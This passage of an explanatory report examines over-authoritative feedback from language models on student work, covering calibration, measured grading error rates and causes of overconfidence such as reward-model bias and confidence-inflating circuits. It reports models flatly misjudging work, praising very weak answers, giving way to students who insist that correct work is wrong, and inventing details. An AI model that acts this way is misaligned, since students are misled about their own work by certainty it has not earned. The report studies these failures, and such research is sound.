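# Over-authoritative feedback from language models, and whether smaller models give less of it

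## What it means for feedback to be over-authoritative

Formative feedback is commentary that helps a learner improve a piece of work, as opposed to a grade, which records how good the work was. A tutor who writes "your second example contradicts your first" in the margin of an essay is giving formative feedback. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) builds on two reviews that remain a common starting point for research on formative feedback. The education researchers Hattie and Timperley (2007) held that effective feedback answers three questions for learners: where they are going, how they are doing, and what to do next. Shute (2008) added that it should verify whether an answer is correct and explain why. Feedback that does these things depends on a judgment about the work, which can be wrong.

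Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write such comments too. Someone gives the model a prompt containing the student's work and some instructions, and the model returns text. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský, 2026) describes a case at a Czech university, where teams of students wrote reports on a simulated phishing attack. The prompt casts the model as an instructor on the course, describes the assignment, and includes a rubric and an example of a good report. The rubric gives one point, for instance, if the report mentions that the response team took down the phishing site. The model must award 0 or 1 point for each criterion and "provide only brief, constructive feedback". It returns the scores and comments in a fixed format that other software can read. The instructions printed in the paper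 do not mention how sure the model should sound.

The model generates its reply one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. It produces both the verdict and its phrasing this way, so a "probably" in the reply isn't guaranteed to reflect how often such verdicts are right.

### Certainty conveyed and certainty deserved

Feedback is over-authoritative when its wording carries more certainty than the reliability of the judgment behind it supports. As a subtraction:

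over-authority = certainty conveyed − certainty deserved

The certainty conveyed is the probability that a typical reader would assign to the claim after reading the comment. The certainty deserved is the share of the model's judgments of that kind that are right. Subtracting the second from the first gives a positive number if the comment sounds too certain and a negative number if it sounds too tentative.

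Suppose a student argues that school uniforms reduce bullying and cites a survey. A model judges that the survey does not support the argument, and it is right about such things 70% of the time. It could word the comment in at least these ways:

| Wording | Comment | Conveyed | Deserved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The survey in your second paragraph does not support your thesis. | 95% | 70% | +25 points |
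| Hedged | The survey in your second paragraph probably does not support your thesis. | 68% | 70% | −2 points |
| Over-hedged | It could be that the survey in your second paragraph perhaps does not support your thesis. | 49% | 70% | −21 points |

The essay and the 70% are invented. The values for the hedges (words that lower the certainty of a claim) come from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compiled a table from psychological studies of how people interpret 115 expressions of certainty. The table puts "probable" at 68%, "it could be" at just under 50% and "perhaps" at 48%. Listeners tend to average two such expressions when they appear in the same sentence, which gives the 49% in the last row. The flat comment contains no such expression, so its 95% is an assumption, borrowed from the value for "virtually certain". The flat comment is over-authoritative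 even though it contains no booster (a word such as "clearly" or "definitely" that raises the certainty of a claim). The over-hedged comment also misleads the student, because it presents a judgment that is right 70% of the time as if it were right only half the time.

All these readings are averages. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere between 17% and 89%, so two students can interpret the same hedge quite differently.

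The closest published parallel is in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024), which calls an explanation over-assertive when its language implies more certainty than the model's confidence or accuracy warrants. The choice between confidence and accuracy matters for teaching, because a model can assign a very high probability to a mistaken verdict. Unhedged wording then matches the model's confidence, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) would count the result as an "honest mistake", but the student is still misled. The definition above therefore compares wording with reliability.

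Individual claims within a comment can also be over-authoritative. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a response as a sequence of assertions, each with its own degree of decisiveness. For example, a model might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then hedge about the year he was born. Similarly, a comment on an essay can sound equally sure that a citation is missing and that the argument is circular, when only the first claim warrants that confidence.

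### Harshness, directiveness and error

Feedback can be over-authoritative without being harsh, although people sometimes use "authoritative" to mean negative in tone. Unearned praise is also a judgment, and a flat "your explanation is excellent" can be as over-authoritative as a flat condemnation. Automated feedback tends to be too positive. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares comments by university instructors and language models on the same answers, using an automatic measure of sentiment in which negative numbers indicate negative tone. For answers with human grades of 0 to 2, the instructors averaged −0.07 and the models between +0.17 and +0.26. The models included praise in 47 to 57% of their comments on these very weak answers, against 22.6% for the instructors. A comment's tone can also be at odds with its accuracy, as in two of the sample comments that Chen and colleagues rated.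 One begins "Super close!" but steers the student towards something that was not the problem, and it received no points for identifying a flaw. The other opens with "Incorrect answer" and refers to "the student" in the third person. It scored zero for conversational language but full marks for identifying the flaw.

Directiveness concerns who decides what to do next. A directive comment prescribes a change, while a facilitative one prompts the writer to think. In *SEFORA*, Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026) collected instructors' feedback on 564 drafts of college essays and found it overwhelmingly facilitative. Facilitative comments can still be overconfident. "Why did you leave out the counter-argument?" takes for granted that the counter-argument is missing, and if the student did include it, the question misinforms them about their own essay with no sign of doubt. Directive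 comments can also be hedged, as in "you might want to move this paragraph up."

Plain error is the hardest of these to distinguish from over-authority, because the two so often occur together. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. They treat an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis that the reader can weigh. A true comment can also be over-authoritative, for example when a model flatly states that an argument is circular but is right about circular arguments only half the time. No one can tell this from the comment alone, because reliability has to be judged across many comments.

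### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and it is the standard tool for comparing the two over many judgments. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains it with a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a number of days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

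The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the judgments into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of judgments in group b and N the total number. Take 100 comments on student essays. The model words 60 of them as certain, which readers take as 95%, and 48 of these are right, an accuracy of 80%. It hedges the other 40, which readers take as 60%, and 24 of these are right, an accuracy of exactly 60%. Then:

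ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0 = 0.09

The ECE comes entirely from the comments that sound certain. A student who trusts their wording would expect three mistakes in 60 comments, but there are twelve. The hedged comments contain sixteen mistakes but add nothing to the ECE, because a student would expect that many from their wording.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If 30 of the 40 hedged comments had been right, the hedged group would have been underconfident by 15 points while the certain group remained overconfident by 15. The ECE would have risen to 0.15, even though average confidence would have exceeded average accuracy by only 3 points. Detecting over-authority therefore requires looking at the groups separately. ECE also depends on how the examples are grouped. Pavlovic shows this by sorting a small set of examples first into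 five bins and then into ten.

Feedback can also have a low ECE and still be useless as a guide. Suppose the model attached "quite likely" to all 100 comments, and 72 of them were right. Readers take that phrase to mean about 72%, so the ECE would be practically zero, but the student would have no idea which 28 comments to distrust. Yona and colleagues call the missing property discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by their confidence, and point out that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal".

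The calculation also requires a correct answer for each judgment, but teachers can reasonably disagree about whether a paragraph supports a thesis. For such cases, Pavlovic describes an alternative that compares the model's probabilities with the spread of human opinion. If six of ten markers think the paragraph doesn't support the thesis, a well-calibrated model would give that judgment a probability of 60%. This is probably the better standard for essays, but it requires many markers for each essay, and few courses could afford them.

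### Why authority matters in teaching

Misplaced certainty is a problem in any advice, but it is worse in teaching because the person reading the comment usually can't easily check it. A student who could already tell whether the survey supports the thesis would hardly need the comment. Ghafouri and colleagues note that users can't see a model's internal certainty, which leaves the wording as their main evidence of how sure they should be.

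In philosophy, a source has epistemic authority when others accept its judgments as grounds for belief. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines where this authority comes from in assessment. A teacher's judgment carries weight because the teacher is trained and certified, because a student can contest the judgment with another teacher or a textbook, and because the teacher answers for it if it is wrong. Teachers still make mistakes, but someone can find and correct them. A language model has no such backing, yet students consult it to decide whether they have understood something and what to study next. Li and colleagues say that the model thereby gains authority in practice without the usual accountability.

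Their argument is conceptual, without measurements, and in places it goes too far. They hold that educators cannot correct particular judgments of a model. That may be true of its internal parameters, but a teacher who reads the comments before the students do can delete one. Kafle and colleagues offer their pipeline as help for graders under human oversight, so a student can still appeal to a person. The argument is much stronger when a student pastes an essay into a chatbot at home, without the second opinion or appeal that a school would offer, and has to rely on the hedges and boosters to judge how far to trust the feedback.

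### Small and large models

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Here, a small language model is one with up to about 10 billion parameters. This follows *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), which defines a small model as one that runs acceptably on a common consumer device and puts most models under 10 billion in that class. The boundary is a convention, and *Less Is More* (2026), on building a model into a mobile app, uses "small" for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Much of the interest in size comes from memory requirements. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at the common 16-bit precision and half that at 8-bit, which a good desktop computer can hold. A school that runs such a model can keep students' work on its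 own machines. Kafle and colleagues ran text models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on consumer-grade hardware and compared them with a 120-billion-parameter model on a data-center chip.

Large models have many more parameters. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 1 trillion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Many large models need more than one number to describe their size because they use only some of their parameters at a time. In these mixture-of-experts models, a routing function sends each piece of text through only a few of many sub-networks, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*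 (2026). Some commercial developers do not disclose parameter counts, so *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) leaves the frontier models out of its per-parameter comparison. The cleanest comparisons are therefore between models of different sizes from the same openly documented family, though even these can differ in their training.

Model size could affect over-authority through accuracy or through wording. Suppose two models word every comment flatly, so that readers take each comment as 95% certain. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 80%, the small model overclaims by 35 points and the large one by 15. But if the small model opened its comments with "it seems", which people read as 59% certain, its over-authority would nearly disappear. It would then be less over-authoritative than the large model despite being less accurate. Whether small models actually hedge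 more is an empirical question, and post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may matter more than size.

No published study appears to have measured authoritative tone in feedback across model sizes. This report therefore has to infer the answer from related measurements of how often models of different sizes misjudge student work, how much confidence they state on other tasks, and how they phrase their responses.

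## How often the judgments in model feedback are wrong

Most of the evidence on how often models misjudge student work comes from mathematics, statistics and programming, where researchers can check a model's judgment against an answer key. Error rates in these subjects range from about 1% to nearly 90%, depending on what the model is judging and which kind of mistake is counted.

Four kinds of mistake need separate figures. In feedback on the school uniforms essay, a model can mark correct work as wrong, for example with a comment that the survey doesn't support the thesis when it does. It can mark incorrect work as right, for example by praising an irrelevant survey. It can miss a misconception, for example by criticizing the argument as weak without pointing out that the student has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Such a comment may contain no false sentence to hedge. Finally, a model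 can describe something that isn't in the essay, such as a quotation the student never used.

### A statistics exam with the answers supplied

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked every comment that GPT-4 (version 0613) wrote on a mock exam at LMU Munich. Seventy students in an introductory statistics course worked through 38 exercises on an online platform. For each answer, the platform sent the model the task, the scoring guidelines and the instructors' solution, so the model did not have to solve the exercises itself. It was instructed to use positive, motivating language, and the instructions did not mention uncertainty.

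One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments and marked 167 of them (6.99%) as possibly misleading to a first-semester student. A second researcher checked only the marked comments, so any errors the first missed were not counted.

On average, the comments were right about 93% of the time. If students read flat wording as 95% certain, as assumed earlier, it was hardly over-authoritative. But the errors were unevenly spread across exercises. Thirteen exercises had none, while two had more than 30 each. In one of these, students had to take quartiles from a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the old one, which made almost half of the comments on that exercise wrong. Flat wording there overstated the comments' reliability by more than 40 percentage points. In the other, the model treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household has children) as the number of children.

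Comments on incorrect answers, where students most needed an explanation, were also less reliable. About 11% of them contained an error, compared with 3% of the comments on correct answers.

Some of the errors were easy to spot. GPT-4 told ten students that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the answer was 30 cents, and it brought birds and fish into a table about dogs and cats. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent explanations that get a statistical concept wrong. Eight comments, for example, confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. A beginner is unlikely to notice such an error and doesn't expect false information in class. The researchers did not test whether students noticed the errors, but 93% of those who answered a later survey called the comments useful.

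Nobody seems to have repeated the error count with a newer model. *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) reports a second mock exam and compares GPT-4 with GPT-4o, but it records what the comments contained (a verdict, an explanation, study advice), not whether they were true. Microsoft had by then withdrawn GPT-4 from its cloud platform.

### Tests with planted errors and with real handwriting

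Researchers have tested newer models differently, by planting the errors themselves so that they know where each one is. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) used 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of bars in which engineering students calculate the forces. Software turned each verified solution into a student's worked answer and planted a single mistake in some of the answers, such as swapping tension and compression. The researchers then asked thirteen models, "Is my work correct?" The models included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all current when the study appeared in October 2026.

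The models detected the mistake and identified the right step in 90.4 to 100% of cases. They marked incorrect work as correct in 30 of 2,795 attempts, or about 1%. Apostolakis and colleagues regard this accuracy as an upper bound on what to expect in practice. The answers were typed and divided into numbered steps. Each contained only one mistake, nearly always in step one or two, so its location was easy to guess.

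The same models were much worse at accepting correct work. In another part of the test, the student's solution was correct but the student insisted that it was wrong, citing friends, the professor and the answer key. Across all thirteen models, 21% of the replies agreed that the work was wrong. Even when a model had solved the problem itself, it rejected the correct solution in between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions, so skill at solving a problem is a poor guide to how a model will judge someone else's answer. The researchers never asked about correct work in a neutral way, so some of these rejections may have come from a general tendency to find fault rather than from the student's insistence, and the test can't show how many.

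Models have improved quickly at this task. A September 2025 paper that covered models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B was titled *LLMs cannot spot math errors*. The newer models were given different problems, though, and tidy typed solutions may make them look better than they are.

In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,030 images of schoolchildren's handwritten mathematics and compared the models' answers about each image with teachers' answers. The models did worst on questions about whether the child had made an error. Some models reported errors that weren't there and others overlooked real ones, with no consistent pattern even among models from the same developer. On yes-or-no questions about correctness, some models scored barely better than chance.

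Poor handwriting was only part of the problem. The models judged errors better when Lucy and colleagues added a teacher's written description of the image, but still not as well as they answered other kinds of question without the description. The eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all came out in 2025. None of them took the truss test, so newer models, cleaner work or both could explain the gap between the two studies.

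Feedback on code looks fairly reliable, though the evidence is thinner. Teachers in *Partnering with AI* (2025) rated 55 of 60 model responses to student programs as correct and the other five as partly correct. One teacher remarked that finding such small errors by hand might take five minutes, so a teacher reading quickly could plausibly also miss a fault in the model's response. Reliability also depends on the topic. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write hints for a web development course and concluded that the hints were worse for technologies released after the model's training data ended.

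### Misconceptions behind right answers

A correct answer can hide a misconception. In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) describe a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". The result, −3, is correct. The same rule applied to (−5) − (−8) also gives −3, but the correct answer is 3.

They tested whether models could catch such cases in short written explanations from a mathematics platform. Each model received a mark scheme and could call the reasoning clear, call it flawed, or say that it needed clarification. The test set contained 61 right answers with flawed reasoning and 2,221 with sound reasoning:

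| | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reasoning that the model called flawed | 70.5% | 83.6% |
| Sound reasoning that the model called flawed | 8.9% | 18.0% |
| False alarms for each real case found | about 5 | about 8 |
| Share of "flawed" verdicts that were right | about 18% | about 11% |

Gemma 4 found more of the misconceptions, five out of six, but most of those it reported weren't real. Right answers with flawed reasoning made up only 1.6% of responses on the platform, so even a modest false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than real cases. Suppose Gemma 4 flatly told each student it flagged, "You have misunderstood negative numbers." If the students read that as 95% certain, the comment would be over-authoritative by 84 points, because it would be right only about 11% of the time.

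The opposite verdict was very reliable. Gemma 4 called the reasoning clear in almost 1,400 of these answers, and only about three of them contained a misconception. Saying "your method is sound" without a hedge would have been justified, while "your method is flawed" needed a strong hedge or a second look. Two verdicts from the same model on the same question can therefore deserve very different levels of certainty, which an overall accuracy figure would hide.

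These numbers depend on how common misconceptions are. Two of the 15 questions in the data produced 71% of the hidden misconceptions, and a model that reports a misconception would be more likely to be right on a question that invites that particular mistake. The numbers also depend on what the model is given. Without the mark scheme, Gemma 4 found just as many misconceptions but wrongly flagged 25.4% of the sound answers, up from 18.0%. Someone who pastes homework into a chatbot is unlikely to have a mark scheme.

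### Misconceptions in weak answers

Catching misconceptions matters most in weak answers. *Beyond Score Accuracy*, published in October 2026, compares instructors' comments on 3,041 answers to open-ended computer science questions with comments from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All three models had the instructor's ideal answer. The instructors flagged a conceptual error in 15.0% of their comments and the models in 4.8 to 7.4%. For answers with grades of 0 to 2 out of 10, the instructors' figure rose to 31.5%, while the models' stayed at 5 to 7%. On these same answers, the models gave praise more than twice as often as the instructors. They also suggested improvements in 60 to 77% of their comments, compared with 3.3% for the instructors. The models' comments typically listed what the student had left out and rarely mentioned what the student had misunderstood.

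The method is crude because a computer program searched the comments for strings such as "confus" and "incorrect", and would miss a comment that corrected a misunderstanding in other words. The models also wrote much less, averaging 23 to 28 words against the instructors' 59. The overall gap disappears after adjusting for length, since both flagged a conceptual error roughly once every 400 words. A gap remains on the weakest answers, where the instructors flagged errors about twice as often per word as usual and the models did not increase their rate. *Beyond Score Accuracy* warns that newer models may behave differently.

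A comparison of seven older models points the same way, but more weakly. Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, collected feedback on 35 group projects in which trainee teachers redesigned a lesson that had failed. The models were those available in September 2024:

| Model | Comments with praise (of 35) | Comments correcting an error (of 35) | Comments criticizing content (of 35) |
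|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 0 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35 | 5 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Mistral Large | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Qwen2 72B | 35 | 5 | 30 |

Every model included praise in all of its comments and corrections in at most five. Most of the models also criticized the content, and each criticized the approach in at least 26 comments. The study did not count the errors in the projects, so there may have been few to correct, and it can't show how many the models missed. GPT-4o classified the feedback, including its own, and counted a suggestion to make one objective "more specific and measurable" as a correction. The study did not include any of these models' successors.

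There is no error rate to report for essays. The closest measure comes from Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, who compared each point in a model's feedback with the points that instructors had made about the same paragraph. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's points that matched with the share of the instructors' points that the model covered. None of the 74 combinations of models and settings scored above 0.4. The models' feedback therefore missed much of what the instructors raised, but a point that no instructor made can still be true.

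### Comments on things that are not there

Invented content used to be common in model feedback. A 2024 study by Jia and colleagues, cited by Ippisch and colleagues, found hallucination rates of 23.5% for feedback from GPT-3.5 and 27.2% for feedback from BART, an older model trained specifically for the task. These rates are too outdated to describe current models.

Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, had ten later models each write 200 comments on computer science assignments. An LLM judge (a language model that rates other models' output) looked for comments that misread the assignment or the submission, contradicted themselves or got facts wrong. It flagged 0.5% of the comments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1% of those by GPT-4.1 and 19.5% of those by GPT-4.1 nano, one of the smallest models in the comparison. The low figures are less certain than they look, because the judge was itself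 a version of GPT-4.1 and its agreement with human reviewers about such errors, corrected for chance, was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human reviewers averaged 0.70. The ranking is probably sound for a gap as large as the one between 1% and 19.5%, but the results don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro misreads only one submission in 200.

In the handwriting study, models may have invented some details by describing the expected answer instead of the student's actual work. One question asked how many squares a child had drawn to represent cups of red paint. The child had drawn twelve, but the model answered nine, the number in a correct solution. Between 29% and 35% of the models' wrong descriptions of faulty work matched what successful classmates had done. These errors are particularly awkward for teachers because they hide the mistake that needs attention.

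### Unearned reassurance

Missed errors would matter less if students treated a comment as a partial check, but a comment that praises an answer and lists two small omissions implies that the rest is fine. If it isn't, that implication is over-authoritative, even if every sentence in the comment is true.

The figures from *Beyond Score Accuracy* allow a rough estimate of how often the lack of a warning is misleading. Suppose the instructors were right that 31.5% of the weakest answers contained a misconception, and the models flagged 6% of those weakest answers, always correctly. About 27% of the unflagged answers would then contain a misconception, so a student with a very low mark who took the lack of a warning as an all-clear would be wrong that often. On the mathematics platform, an explicit all-clear on a right answer was wrong less than 1% of the time. The models reassured nearly everyone,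 although reassurance is safest for students who are doing well.

Marking a wrong answer as right is also the error that students are least likely to catch. They have no reason to check the answer again or complain, as they would if a correct answer were marked wrong. Ippisch and colleagues cite earlier research in which students found this error harder to detect.

Detailed scores can make the reassurance more convincing. The three models in *Beyond Score Accuracy* rated each answer separately for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these ratings rose and fell almost together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. A student who sees good marks for both coverage and reasoning learns little more than they would from the coverage mark alone, but may reasonably believe that the model examined the reasoning and found nothing wrong.

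## Why models state more confidence than their accuracy supports

A model that misjudges a student's work could limit the damage by sounding unsure, but models seldom sound unsure when they are wrong, at least on factual questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open models on 142 questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail removed, and coded how certain the answers sounded. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged some hedging.

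### Two ways to measure a model's confidence

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose a prompt asks whether the survey in the school uniforms essay supports the thesis, and allows only "yes" or "no". If the model assigns 70% to "no" and 30% to "yes", its confidence in "no" is 70%. A variant called P(True) uses the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether a given answer to a question is correct. These methods work best for short answers, because the probabilities for a whole paragraph of feedback also depend on how many other ways there are to phrase the same point. Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities.

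Verbalized confidence is the confidence expressed in a model's output. A user can ask for a percentage or for a choice among phrases such as "almost certain". The model generates its reply like any other text, so it may output "90%" even if it assigned a probability of 70% to its answer, "no".

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence ratings. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its answers. Its internal activity at the line break after each answer already contained an evaluation of that answer, before the prompt asked for a rating. When the researchers copied this activity from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the rating step's access to the question and answer made little difference. The model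 therefore seems to evaluate an answer as it finishes writing it, and to retrieve that evaluation when asked for a rating. The activity at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while token probabilities explained 10%, so stated confidence is apparently a separate assessment and not just a rough report of those probabilities.

A separate assessment of confidence can still be useful. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Gemma's ratings scored 0.71 and its token probabilities 0.75, while the unprompted wording that Sadi and colleagues coded scored 0.56. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and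 colleagues, 2026) reports much higher values for stated confidence, 0.956 and 0.937, but it used only 100 trivia questions, and its two models made 17 errors between them. Rewording the request also shifted the scores by 4 to 8 points on average. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which stated confidence did hardly better than chance, although simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions.

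A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly overconfident. For example, a model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one separates right from wrong perfectly.

### What models learn from human text

One proposed cause is that people mostly write about what they know. Someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened rarely writes about it, so a model's training text contains many confident statements and few admissions of ignorance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments suggesting that a model's stated confidence imitates the language of its training text rather than reflecting its real uncertainty.

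Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for this imitation in models with public training data. For each test question, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer (relevant documents) and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score (generic documents), then estimated which had more influence on the score. In OLMo 2 13B, relevant documents had more influence in only 78 comparisons for every 100 in which generic ones did, so the model may have learned to sound confident without much regard to the subject. In OLMo 2 7B, the ratio was 142 to 100 in favor of relevant documents. Imitation is therefore at best a partial explanation, and estimates of this kind are noisy.

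Pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, tends to leave its token probabilities well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Training penalizes the model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave too much probability to the continuations it favored, scaling all those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess.

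Good calibration doesn't prevent errors, though. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. At this stage, the model's probabilities would still indicate roughly how likely such errors are.

### What post-training adds

Post-training makes a model's token probabilities a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase (0.13) came from post-training itself. The rest came from the chat format, which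 labels each message as the user's or the assistant's.

The standard explanation, which comes from work on earlier chatbots, is that training rewards confident answers. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested a range of reward models and found that all of them favored responses with high stated confidence, though by varying amounts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that this bias often applies whether or not the response is correct.

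A chatbot trained with a reward model biased toward confident answers earns a higher reward for saying "95% sure" than "60% sure" without becoming more accurate. Post-training methods have changed since 2024, so it is unclear how strong this bias is in current reward models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also judge models by their scores on tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward bluffing, just as many exams do for students. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined score answers this way. If a wrong answer cost 9 points instead, the expected score for answering would be

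p − 9(1 − p)

where p is the probability of being right. Answering would then beat "I don't know" only if p were above 90%.

Experiments suggest that incentives shape stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared reward schemes that favor overconfidence with schemes that favor underconfidence, and the trained models tended to shift in the direction their scheme favored.

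*Wrong with Confidence* shows that models readily guess when a question is incomplete. One question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in a third of such cases. They answered the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot similarly lacks information when it comments on an essay without having seen the assignment.

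The argument about tests explains guessing better than it explains unhedged wording. A test that checks only the final answer gives "September 30" and "probably September 30" the same mark, so it doesn't reward dropping the "probably". Raters' preferences are a more likely cause of the unhedged wording. Automated marking can also force a guess, as when the all-or-nothing scoring of the phishing reports left no way to record that a report was unclear.

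### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. They put factual questions to two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 99. When a model got a question wrong, they replaced its answer with the correct one and asked for the score again. For the search, they kept the cases in which the model's preference for high scores was much stronger with its own wrong answer than with the correct one.

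They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the preference for high scores (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30). A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the preference. In Qwen, these were nearly all MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. In Llama, two attention heads, which carry information between positions, also contributed. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high scores.

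The researchers also turned down the top ten components while the model was producing its score. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, this cut the ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. On MMLU the best reductions were 33% and 57%. A low ECE can be misleading here, as it can with uniform hedging. Llama's lowest ECE came with a worse Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome) than a gentler adjustment produced, so the stronger adjustment may have made the scores more uniform as well as lower.

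The circuit seems to favor the model's original answer, largely regardless of whether the alternative is true, so it is not a faulty error detector. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect" instead of "politician". In a control experiment on Qwen, the researchers replaced "architect" with other wrong answers, such as the plausible "priest" and the absurd "board game". Across the questions they tested, plausible wrong answers lowered the preference for high scores almost as much as correct ones did, and unrelated answers lowered it slightly more.

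These results come from selected cases. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence and the search found a completely different set of top components, so the network as a whole does respond to whether an answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues found a similar circuit in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen but did not test anything larger. They also studied only scores given on request, so it is unknown whether the same components make unprompted comments sound too certain.

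### Words, numbers and "I don't know"

The form in which a model expresses doubt makes a difference too. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Is it in the blue box? The right response is that it might be. On puzzles that the clues left open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in:

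- 14% of cases when it answered in words
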